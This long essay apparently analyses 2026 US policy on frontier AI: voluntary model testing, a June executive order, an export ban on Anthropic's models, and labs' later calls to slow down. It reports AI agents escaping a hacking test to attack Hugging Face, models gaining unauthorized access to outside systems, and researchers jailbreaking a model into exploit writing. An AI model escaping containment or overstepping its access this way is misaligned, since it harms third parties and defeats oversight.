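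From the beginning, officials both feared the model and wanted to use it themselves. They opposed Anthropic's plan to expand access to Mythos from about 50 companies to about 120. They cited security, but Platformer reports that they also worried Anthropic would not have enough computing power left to serve the government. Anthropic denied this.

On May 5, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let CAISI, which is part of the government's standards agency, NIST, test their models before release. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* explains that developers often provide versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. It mentions no power to stop a release. Sources at the leading companies told Axios that they saw a need to work with the government partly to avoid harsher measures, so the companies' cooperation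 may reflect fear of regulation more than fear of AI.

### The order Trump cancelled and then signed

The White House had meanwhile drafted an executive order. An early version would have made reviews mandatory, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. By late May, the draft called for developers to volunteer their models for up to 90 days before release, with no penalties for refusing. Some people in the industry wanted 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026).

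Trump was due to sign the executive order on May 21 but called off the ceremony that day. He told reporters that he disliked parts of the order and did not want to get in the way of the United States' lead over China. Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order* reported that Sacks, Elon Musk of xAI and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta had all spoken to him in the preceding hours. One of its sources said Trump "just hates regulation". Nextgov's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026) reported another explanation, that several chief executives could not attend.

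The industry was divided over the order. OpenAI supported it, according to Semafor, while Elon Musk, who owns xAI, helped to stop it 16 days after xAI had agreed to government testing. Semafor also reported that Musk and the order's other opponents found sympathetic officials in the National Economic Council, whose director had just compared AI models to drugs.

Within days, *The AI Safety Executive Order That Wasn't* (Lee, 2026) concluded that the administration had kept its existing attitude despite the evidence from Mythos, and that federal regulation was on hold indefinitely. Four days later, on June 2, Trump signed a weaker version of the order.

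The final text is in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Its main terms are:

- The director of the NSA decides which models count as "covered frontier models", using classified tests of their hacking ability.
- Developers may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners".
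- Developers and the government choose together which partners get early access.
- The Treasury Department sets up a clearinghouse through which officials and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes.
- Nothing in the section on frontier models authorizes a mandatory license or approval before release.

Under the order, the 30 days come before release to trusted partners, which may happen weeks before public release. Many news stories instead described them as a review before public release.

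Unlike Biden's revoked order, Trump's relies on voluntary participation and selects models by their abilities instead of by computing power. Officials had a reason to measure ability directly after seeing one model find thousands of software flaws, but they measured only the ability they had seen. The order would not cover a model that could help someone make a biological weapon unless that model was also good at hacking, and it does not address the possibility of losing control of an AI system.

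The order also focused on finding software flaws. Matthew Ferren of the Council on Foreign Relations, a research organization, pointed out that getting everyone to install the fixes is often harder (PPC Land, 2026). The federal government had recently cut many of the cybersecurity staff who would coordinate that work.

### The ban on foreign access

On June 9, Anthropic released the same model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners in Glasswing. Three days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a license before exporting either model or giving any foreign person access to it. The law firm Mayer Brown wrote in *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) that applying export controls to AI models and access to them was unprecedented.

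The order arrived at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon and took effect immediately. It applied to foreigners living in the United States and even to Anthropic's foreign employees. The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched both models off for everyone.

Lutnick's letter did not explain the danger, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company objected that if the government applied the same standard to every developer, nobody could release a new frontier model. It still wanted officials to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a transparent process set out in law.

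Anthropic later traced the ban to a report by Amazon researchers, who had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws. In one case, the model also wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) states that every model the company tested could produce the same demonstration, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

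Anthropic had an interest in that result, but the government published no technical rebuttal. If Anthropic is right, Fable 5's behavior in the report did not justify a ban. Officials were reacting to the capabilities they already knew Mythos had, and to the chance that a better trick might unlock them.

Dislike of Anthropic may also have contributed. But the government asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners too, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). OpenAI complied. Amodei had reportedly resisted earlier requests to withdraw Fable voluntarily, which might be why Anthropic received an order instead.

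On June 26, the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to more than 100 American companies and agencies, and four days later it lifted all the controls. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. The company promised the government earlier access to its models and safeguards, quick warnings about jailbreaks, and computing power for joint research.

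Anthropic also began drafting a shared scale for the severity of jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The scale would measure how much ability a jailbreak unlocks, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack and how easy it is to find. Sutskever expected this sort of technical cooperation between rivals, but here a government ban had prompted it. Bove (2026) noted in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* that Anthropic had another reason to resolve the dispute, because it was preparing to sell shares and investors would not like a company whose products the government could turn off.

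### What allies lost

The ban treated close allies the same as adversaries. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before its release. Three days after the release, Anthropic could no longer legally serve the institute's non-American staff, who made up nearly all of its workforce. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) argued that keeping such institutes out weakens the evidence and trust that countries would need in a shared crisis. The ban also denied the models to foreign defenders, who use much of the same software as Americans.

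The European Union had access for an even shorter time. On June 1, after weeks of talks, the European Commission confirmed that it had reached an agreement with Anthropic to use Mythos, but the ban ended that access within days. CNBC's sources, as cited by PPC Land, said Anthropic had told the Commission that it needed permission from Washington. They also said the US government generally opposed sharing the model with other governments because it wanted to remain the leader in AI.

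The ban's immediate effects may have been small. While it was in force, AI Frontiers' *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* argued that Europe was not yet much worse off and that access would probably return, partly because American AI companies depend on foreign staff. Fable 5 returned within three weeks, but when the controls ended, Anthropic was still working with the government to extend Mythos 5 to its international partners.

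The damage to trust could last longer. Researchers at the University of Surrey advised mid-sized countries to negotiate guaranteed access with other governments instead of relying on contracts with companies. A country that expects to lose access to an American model without warning has more reason to build its own or use a Chinese one, and either would make a future agreement on the pace of AI development harder to reach.

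### A vetting plan that few people could read

The administration finished the voluntary framework by its August 1 deadline and went through it with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia on August 4. The framework was still secret on September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026) quotes Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, who objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

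Secrecy about the hacking tests is easy to defend, because the details could help attackers or let developers train a model to score below the threshold. Secrecy about the rules on confidentiality and access is harder to justify. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that nobody outside the process knew whether a foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner.

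Secrecy also makes the tests less useful. As in the two-company game, both sides must be convinced of a danger. A classified result can't reassure or frighten China, so if American officials find something alarming, the two governments will not share the knowledge they would need to hold back together.

The White House's AI vetting plan would not cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, according to three people familiar with the plan cited in *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026). These models were less capable than the best American ones, but PPC Land reported that researchers had already shown that open-weight systems could reproduce Mythos-style reasoning about software flaws. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off within hours, but nobody can recall an open-weight model once people have copies.

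The review may not be entirely voluntary in practice. The Next Web argued that classified tests and undisclosed thresholds made it a gate that companies could not publicly challenge. The June ban also puts pressure on companies to agree to a review, because it showed that the Commerce Department can restrict a finished product overnight.

### Shared risk or strategic asset?

Fixing a flaw in Linux protects both an American bank and a German hospital, while keeping the tool that finds such flaws away from foreigners mainly protects an American advantage. One way to tell whether a measure serves shared safety or national advantage is to ask whether it would still do good if every country copied it. Everyone would be safer if all countries tested their strongest models before release and shared fixes for common software. But if each country reserved its strongest models for its own citizens,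 defenders everywhere would have fewer tools, and governments would know less about each other's systems.

| Measure | Could it compel a company? | What it does about a shared risk | What advantage it keeps for the United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing agreements, May 5 | No | Finds dangers before release | American officials learn first what new models can do |
| Executive order, June 2 | No | Speeds up fixes to software used worldwide | Officials help choose who gets early access |
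| Access ban, June 12 | Yes | Keeps the models from foreign attackers, but also from foreign defenders | Reserves the models for Americans |
| Partial release, June 26 | Yes | Lets some defenders resume work | All the approved organizations are American |
| Vetting plan, August | No | Checks the strongest American models for hacking ability | Keeps the terms and results secret |

The government relied on companies to share information voluntarily but used its legal powers to keep foreigners out. It may have had few other tools, since Congress had passed no law that let officials stop a dangerous release, and export controls were available that afternoon. But haste does not explain the decision, two weeks later, to restore access first to American organizations alone.

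None of these measures slowed the development of more capable models. As Chatham House pointed out, restrictions on release leave companies free to keep improving the models they use internally.

### Would Washington have acted without Mythos?

The timing suggests Mythos mattered a great deal. At the end of June, Anthropic wrote that it had worked with officials for ten weeks as they developed the order's approach. That puts the start around April 21, two weeks after Anthropic announced the model. Hassett named Mythos as the model that any new process would probably cover first. PPC Land reported that experts at the Council on Foreign Relations also thought concern about Mythos had sped up the order.

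But some of the work predated Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites two sources on a security framework in the White House's cyber office, and one of them said it was already under way before Mythos. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by early May, the new testing agreements built on earlier ones, and the administration's July 2025 plan had already called for such tests.

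The older framework was meant only to have the Pentagon test models that federal, state and local governments were going to use, while the June order dealt with models that companies were about to release to others. Without Mythos, the government would very likely have kept testing models, but it is hard to see why a president who disliked regulation would have signed an order about it that spring. GPT-5.5 reached a similar level within weeks, so another company's model might have caused much the same alarm a little later. That would still support Sutskever's claim, which is about what AI can do rather than any one company's announcement.

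Officials who had seen the same model disagreed about how to respond to it. Axios described a split between national security officials, who feared a major cyberattack, and economic and technology advisers, who feared delays to new products. Trump refused to sign the order on May 21 but signed it on June 2, after the maximum review had been cut from 90 days to 30. Mythos was just as dangerous on both dates, so its capabilities do not explain the change. Mythos strengthened the security officials' case enough to get an order signed, but the economic and technology advisers, with help from the industry, determined how little the order required.

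The congressional elections due in November may also have made the order easier to accept. Fortune (2026) reported, when Trump cancelled the signing, that much of his base favored regulating AI, and Platformer wrote that public anger about data centers was putting the administration at odds with its own voters. But a president looking for votes would have advertised the order, and Trump signed it without a public ceremony and then kept the framework secret. The order also did nothing about data centers.

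## Why did rival AI companies call for slower progress in September 2026?

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei wrote in an essay that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis publicly agreed within nine hours, as Berkowitz recounted in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026). The four led companies at the center of the American AI race, so this was the closest events had come to Sutskever's prediction that fierce competitors would start working together on safety. Amodei said that recent AI systems had changed his mind, which is the kind of reason Sutskever would have expected. But he wrote the essay about seven weeks before an election, while Anthropic was preparing to sell shares, and many critics thought the election and the share sale were his real reasons.

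### From an option to pause to a call to slow down

Anthropic had been moving in this direction since June 4. The company's *When AI builds itself* described how its engineers had gone from copying short pieces of code from a chatbot to having AI agents write entire files. Anthropic thought the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier development if AI began to improve itself faster than society could manage.

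Anthropic did not offer to pause alone, arguing that a single company could do so fairly easily but that this would mainly change who was in the lead. It said a useful pause would need several well-funded companies to agree on what would start it, what would end it and who would oversee it, according to *Anthropic says AI labs need coordinated plan to halt development* (2026), a Reuters story published by ARY News.

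OpenAI had taken a different position the day before, writing that decisions about the pace of AI should not be left to "any one lab, company, or special interest group" and that democratic governments must ultimately set the rules, as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. On June 10, Amodei had also called for governments to have the power to block dangerous models, and warned that biological risks and serious risks from AI autonomy might soon follow the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026).

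By late July, the two companies' positions were closer. *Pacing the Frontier*, the employees' statement that Sutskever signed, came out on July 28 with more than 1,200 initial signers. Fortune (2026) reported that Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it. According to Axios, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape its wording and that he had talked to White House officials about the need to slow down.

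John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on *Pacing the Frontier* that he had signed it because it would help create common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. Yudkowsky had described fire alarms as creating common knowledge in the same way. Schulman also hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

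Hassabis and Musk also made proposals that month. Hassabis, by then chairman of Google DeepMind, suggested an industry-wide standards body that would test frontier models before release and might eventually coordinate a slowdown. According to Business Standard, Musk told The Economist that competitors should review each other's models before release.

All four companies had shown some interest in coordinating before Amodei's essay. In June and July, they and their employees asked for the means to slow down later if necessary, but in September Amodei wrote that slowing down was necessary now.

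### Amodei's three proposals

Amodei wanted companies to use the extra time to align and test their models, run their operations more carefully, and improve interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. He proposed embedded evaluators, as well as coordination among companies in democratic countries and among governments worldwide.

Under the plan for embedded evaluators, every frontier company would give ongoing access to a team from an outside organization such as METR. The team would check whether the company followed its stated safety practices, report incidents, and help assess the training process as well as finished models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* adds that the team would have mostly comparable tools and permissions to the company's own risk assessors. The team could publish its findings without letting the company edit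 them, according to CzechCrunch's *Schopnosti AI začaly děsit i šéfy firem, které ji vyvíjí*. Anthropic committed to this step immediately, whatever its competitors did.

Amodei cited a precedent in banking, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Karpf (2026), in *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, objected that supervisors influence banks only because the government can impose serious penalties. An evaluator without that backing could tell the public that a company had broken its promises but could not make it keep them. Such disclosure would still be useful to rivals, who need to know whether the others are really slowing down.

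Companies in democratic countries would also agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI could improve without adequate checks. One way is to set checkpoints based on a model's abilities. For example, once a model could escape or get around ordinary containment measures, its developer would need certification before going further.

Amodei thought regulation would be the most effective way to control the pace of AI progress because it would also cover companies that did not want to cooperate. But laws take time, so he wanted companies to set voluntary standards in the meantime. Because an agreement between competitors to improve their products more slowly might violate antitrust law, he asked the US government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least enable them.

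Finally, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian governments, chiefly China, starting with narrow agreements. Until then, he thought, American companies could slow down only by as much as they were ahead of Chinese projects, which would otherwise overtake them.

### Why he had rejected a slowdown in 2023

Amodei wrote that slowing down had "made little sense" in 2023 because nobody could have done much with the extra time. That year's models could not act coherently on their own or carry out significant deception or cyberattacks, so researchers could not use them to learn how to prevent such behavior. He compared this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He called the models of 2026 "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what could go wrong. Amodei believed companies could greatly reduce the risk if they gained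 even a year or two before AI reached critical levels of capability and spent that time on alignment.

This is direct testimony that more capable systems made a developer more willing to slow down, though for a somewhat different reason than Sutskever described. Sutskever thought people would begin to feel a danger they had not been able to imagine. Amodei was already worried enough in 2023 to sign the statement on extinction, and by his account the newer systems mainly changed how much he thought a delay could improve safety.

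In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research makes companies more willing to slow down. If having more capable models to study helps researchers learn faster, companies could become more willing to slow down even if their estimates of the danger and the prize stayed the same.

The argument has two weaknesses. Future models will presumably teach researchers even more, so a company could use the same reasoning again to put off slowing down. Amodei also wanted more time for public debate about AI, and people could have used that time just as well in 2023.

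Amodei said two developments had convinced him that pacing was now necessary. One was the attack by OpenAI's agents. The other was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. Readers could not check this claim at the time, but METR's November assessment supported it in Anthropic's case. Amodei is therefore unlikely to have invented the acceleration to impress investors, though he could still choose when to talk about it.

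### An attack and a resignation

In July, OpenAI disclosed that AI agents in one of its hacking tests had left the test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models. Nobody was hurt, and Amodei considered the economic damage minimal. But he worried that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents with similar faults might be able to take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

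Amodei asked every frontier company to act as if the incident had happened to it. According to Business Standard, Anthropic had already found three cases in which its own models gained unauthorized access to other organizations' systems during tests.

People could still disagree about the lesson. OpenAI had given the agents fewer safeguards than its public products have, because it wanted to measure their full hacking ability. Alberto left open whether the year's incidents showed an uncontrollable technology or ordinary negligence, and thought the essay was equally well-timed either way. The difference does matter for Sutskever's claim, because companies can respond to negligence by improving security, but a technology they cannot control is a reason to slow down.

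The incident also did not alarm the public by itself. In ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk*, the writer Jasmine Sun recalled that people were aware of it in mid-August but were much more upset about data centers. She thought this broader anger at the industry then merged with fear of uncontrolled AI agents. If she is right, some of the pressure on AI companies that September was not a reaction to what AI could do.

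On September 8, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic. He had spent three years working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, at OpenAI and then Anthropic. He accused both companies of gambling with people's lives, and about 100 million people saw his posts within two days, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet.

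Coxon, who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, wrote in posts quoted by Outlook Business' *AI Firms Gambling With Our Lives* that many people at OpenAI had not deeply absorbed what was at stake. He said people at Anthropic had, but they believed that nobody else would act responsibly and that they therefore had to get there first. This counts against the simplest form of Sutskever's claim, because a company can understand the danger well and treat it as a reason to race.

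He was nevertheless optimistic about coordination between American companies. The Free Press Journal's *'It Could Kill Us All By The End Of The Decade'* quotes him as writing that warning shots such as the Hugging Face attack had made pacing agreements "more viable". He was less hopeful about preventing a global race, which he thought might require a temporary ban on improving AI's capabilities.

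Some commentators suspected an organized campaign. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) noted that The Wall Street Journal had published its story 18 minutes before Coxon posted. The timing shows that he had planned the announcement with the newspaper, as people seeking attention often do, but it is little evidence of whether he was right. His resignation may help explain why Amodei published when he did, but it came too late to explain the statements of June and July or the September 6 warning by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, that the industry might have to coordinate a slowdown.

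### What the executives agreed to

The replies to Amodei's essay were brief, and only one of them added a commitment.

| Time on September 12 (Eastern) | Executive | Statement | New commitment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 a.m. | Amodei, Anthropic | Companies must slow improvement in their models | Embedded evaluators |
| About 11:00 a.m. | Musk, SpaceX and xAI | "Dario is right" | None |
| 12:30 p.m. | Altman, OpenAI | Agrees that companies need to pace the frontier | Embedded evaluators |
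| 7:00 p.m. | Hassabis, Google DeepMind | The essay points in the right direction, but the details need work | None |

Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither Altman nor Musk had fully endorsed the plan. Altman supported pacing and accepted the evaluators, while Musk mentioned no specific policy. Nobody promised that day to slow the training or delay the release of any model.

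All four had also signed public warnings about AI in 2023, so their belief in the danger predated September 2026. They had changed what they were willing to support, and Amodei, who had rejected the idea of a slowdown in 2023, had changed the most.

Altman matched Anthropic's commitment within two and a half hours. This is how Amodei's "race to the top" is supposed to work. One company adopts a safety practice, and its competitors copy it to avoid looking worse. In a later essay, Amodei described asking new employees to tell the companies they had turned down that they chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice. According to a passage that Zvi quotes, other companies usually became much more interested in the practice after a few employees had done this. The race to the top can spread good practices even among companies that care only about their reputations, but those companies are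 likely to copy the practices that outsiders can see.

### Fear of harsher regulation

Berkowitz suggested that publicly putting safety ahead of growth might be the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown whose terms it had not chosen. The midterm elections were on November 3, and legislators had suddenly realized they could win support by being tough on AI. Some were begging Speaker Mike Johnson to keep the House in session and do something.

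The companies had a lot to lose from proposed legislation. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had just introduced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently. Another bill, from July, would have required AI companies to maintain the technical ability to throttle or shut down a dangerous model. TheWrap noted that Amodei's plan avoided a ban and did not mention a shutdown requirement.

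This explanation fits the timing of the essay and the replies, but it fits Anthropic's earlier record poorly. In 2023, Amodei asked the Senate for regulatory control over the development of AI models, as The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* acknowledges, and three months before his essay he asked for government power to block models. A company that merely wanted to escape regulation would have had little reason to make either request. Anthropic may have wanted to influence which regulation it got, but that was as true in 2023 as just before the midterms.

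The explanation is more plausible for Musk, who in May had helped stop even a voluntary system of government reviews. By September, both the politics and the evidence about AI agents had changed, and his three-word reply does not show which change influenced him.

The immediate threat of federal regulation was also smaller than one might infer from the number of bills. Trump dismissed Amodei's concerns that weekend, and Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate AI, the United States would lose the race to China. Companies that feared new laws had powerful allies but could not be sure who would control Congress after the election.

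### Anthropic's share sale

Anthropic filed confidentially for a public offering on June 1, three days before it called for an option to pause. By September, it was aiming for a valuation of about $2 trillion. Carolina Milanesi, an analyst at Creative Strategies, told TheWrap that "the lab that sells itself on safety has to say something" because it was asking investors to pay for its credibility on safety. TheWrap added that a call for a slowdown could lower Wall Street's expectations of how quickly Anthropic should move.

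However, calling for slower progress was risky for a company about to sell shares, because investors were paying for growth. Martin pointed out in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell in the week after the essay. He thought the market gave companies a strong incentive not to slow down, even if they sincerely believed they should.

The share sale also does not explain the other executives' replies. Google's parent company was already public. Altman announced on the same day that OpenAI would not sell shares in 2026, and told Fortune that doing so would be "ill-advised" given everything that was happening with safety. He gave that interview on the Friday, before Amodei's essay appeared, so he was not simply reacting to it. The decision is some evidence that he took the problem seriously, because delaying a share sale has a cost. But Anthropic was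 beating OpenAI commercially at the time, and OpenAI may also have had financial reasons to wait.

Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observed that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. In his shorter summary, he added that Amodei was very concerned about the danger but not enough to delay the sale. The criticism is reasonable, but delaying the sale would not by itself have slowed AI development. Anthropic could have kept training models with private money, and a company that paused fundraising while its rivals raised more might only have lost ground.

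Amodei and Karpf disagree more fundamentally about whether a company's interests and its morals can coincide. Amodei based his strategy on the idea that Anthropic could succeed commercially by being careful. Karpf thinks the two cannot be aligned, so nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself. If Amodei is right, the fact that Anthropic benefits from a safety proposal is not evidence for or against his sincerity, which is why both sides could read the same essay as proof of their view.

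### Advantage over smaller competitors

Economists call it "regulatory capture" when an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, accused the companies of seeking permission to form a cartel, and Townhall developed the argument. An audit costs large and small companies a similar amount, so large companies can bear it more easily. For example, a hypothetical $20 million annual audit would take 0.1% of the revenue of a company earning $20 billion, but half the revenue of one earning $40 million.

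Townhall contrasted this with product liability, which requires companies to pay for harm their products cause. Liability grows with what a product does, so it would cost Anthropic more than a startup. Amodei's essay did not mention liability. Sacks also preferred liability to a system of government approval. The European Union had already chosen strict liability, with rules due to take effect on December 9, according to Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*.

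The accusation of capture is much more convincing for audits and certification than for pacing. A limit on how fast the best models improve would restrict the leading companies first and give the others a chance to catch up. Townhall itself put Meta's open models, which it considered the most exposed to new rules, only about four months behind the best closed ones. If Anthropic and OpenAI slowed down and Meta did not, that gap would close sooner. Checkpoints would favor the leaders only if companies that reached them later found certification harder to pay for or pass.

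This also suggests a selfish reason for Musk and Hassabis to agree. Alberto thought Anthropic and OpenAI dominated the frontier and that others would find it hard to catch up, so xAI and Google might have expected to gain from a general slowdown. Leaders might support pacing to protect their position and followers might support it to catch up, but they cannot both be right about who would gain.

Critics also doubted that the evaluators would be independent. METR takes no money from AI companies, but The American Conservative reported that part of its funding came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation co-founded by Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, Dario's sister. Such ties are a good reason to use several evaluators and have someone other than the companies being evaluated choose them. Still, METR had already criticized Anthropic's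 February risk report and later criticized the August one too, which an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would be unlikely to do.

### Sacks's challenge

Late on the day the essay appeared, Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government. If they did not, he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture", or an election stunt.

The challenge exposed a weakness in the companies' position. Antitrust law may prevent competitors from agreeing on how fast to improve their models, but it does not stop a company from slowing down by itself or letting evaluators in. According to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026), Altman conceded much of this. He welcomed a federal framework but said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety.

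A company that slowed down alone would provide strong evidence that it meant what it said, but a company's refusal to do so would not show that it was insincere. It might be bluffing, or, like a frightened company in the two-company game, it might sincerely want everyone to slow down but expect its rivals to carry on. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the same fear of being "suckered".

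### Evidence from private conversations

People's private statements are better evidence of their beliefs than an essay, because in private they have no investors or voters to impress. Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers toned down their language for the press but expressed fear privately. That contradicts the theory that they exaggerate the danger to sell their products. However, he is only one witness, and he was trying to persuade people to change course.

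The companies had also been talking privately before September 12. TheWrap, citing The Information, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had discussed a body to coordinate the testing of their models, and that Altman thought they would have to create it without the US government's support. Altman also said that pacing had been a main topic inside OpenAI in recent weeks. The executives therefore probably did not invent their concern that weekend. But companies that wanted to keep out competitors would also discuss common standards in private, so the talks do not show why these companies wanted them.

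The timing is similarly inconclusive. The Hugging Face attack, Coxon's resignation and the September rush to regulate all came too late to have originally caused Anthropic's concern, but they could have influenced when Amodei published, how strongly he wrote and how quickly his competitors agreed. The dates do not rule out the share sale as a cause. If the election or the share sale was the main reason, support for pacing should weaken once that event has passed, so the companies' later conduct is a better test than anything they wrote in September.

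## Have the companies slowed down since?

The executives were still calling for slower progress after the election on November 3 and after Anthropic's shares began trading on November 19, which suggests that neither event was mainly why they had done so before. On November 30, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off training its next model, and a few hours later Sam Altman proposed limits on how intelligent AI should become.

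This is evidence against the share sale as the main motive, but not against fear of regulation. The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development* reported that the Democrats won sweeping victories in the midterms. The threat of tougher laws therefore grew after the election. Investors also did not punish Anthropic for the delay. Its shares rose 15.9% that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, though one day's rise could have had other causes.

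Both OpenAI and Anthropic have held something back since September. Even so, the best models on sale have improved faster than the earlier trend.

### OpenAI halts a model

OpenAI slowed down first. In September it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost", as Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, later wrote in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. On September 28, OpenAI also halted the rollout of a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the model had done worse in safety tests.

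TechCrunch linked the pause to a series of safety incidents. In one, an AI agent got into a public chatbot service during a training task, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). OpenAI was therefore responding to things its models had already done wrong, which fits the warning-shot theory better than Sutskever's idea that people become careful when AI starts to feel powerful.

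OpenAI did slow down, but only briefly. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November, about seven weeks after it halted GPT-6.1. Its decision not to sell shares in 2026 has lasted longer, but that did not delay any model.

### Anthropic's six-week delay

Amodei wrote that Anthropic had decided to require a higher standard of alignment and security for its next generation of models than it could then meet. It therefore delayed pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January. He added that no safety incident, or credible fear of one, had prompted the decision (quoted in StanislavKrym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Anthropic will extend the delay if it is not satisfied by January.

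Anthropic also moved more than 100 additional technical employees to safety-related work and postponed some launches because its safeguards were not strong enough to prevent misuse, according to Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models*.

Under another new rule, Anthropic will wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable. The wait gives people time to study the new model first. In *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, Lotz (2026) describes the rule as experimental and a small first step toward a speed limit on recursive self-improvement.

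The rule probably slows Anthropic only a little, because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a new model would make their work 10% faster, for example, they would lose about a day and a half of progress by waiting 14 days to use it. They would lose much more if a new model doubled their speed, which is also when a check would be most useful. Amodei wants the law to require a wait of 60 to 90 days.

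He called the six-week delay "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. A company with a three-month lead would give up nearly half of it. The delay seems smaller next to METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they used to. At that rate, a company that made no progress for six weeks would still make about 1.8 times as much progress in a year as before (2 × 46/52 ≈ 1.8).

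Progress can also continue during the delay. Companies improve models after pretraining, for example by training them to reason through problems, and Anthropic can keep doing this with the models it already has.

### Is the delay real?

Outsiders cannot easily check what Anthropic would have done otherwise. One of StanislavKrym's readers wondered whether the company had finished pretraining some models and would now use its computing power for the later stages, as it would have done anyway. Another replied that if Anthropic were using the announcement as cover to race ahead, somebody inside would probably expose it. A third did not expect Amodei to fake a pause, because he would lose trust for very little gain.

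Critics have also objected that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay in its October securities filing, before the November 30 announcement. If so, the announcement was not a new concession, but the delay is more credible because investors can sue a company that misleads them in such a filing. Anthropic would also have chosen to delay before it knew who would win the election.

Another criticism is that Anthropic's products arrived on schedule. The company released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on November 9, the same month the delay began. The delay affects a model that customers would not have seen until later, so these releases don't show that it is fake. But nobody outside Anthropic has yet gone without anything because of it.

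Within about a week of the two new Claude models coming out, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied Fable 5.2 on a leading index of AI capabilities. Anthropic still announced at the end of the month that it was waiting until January. This is the best evidence in Anthropic's favor, because a company that only wanted to look careful while it was safely ahead would have had a good reason to change its mind.

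### What the evaluators can see

In September, Amodei and Altman both promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access like an employee's. Anthropic has come much closer than OpenAI to keeping that promise.

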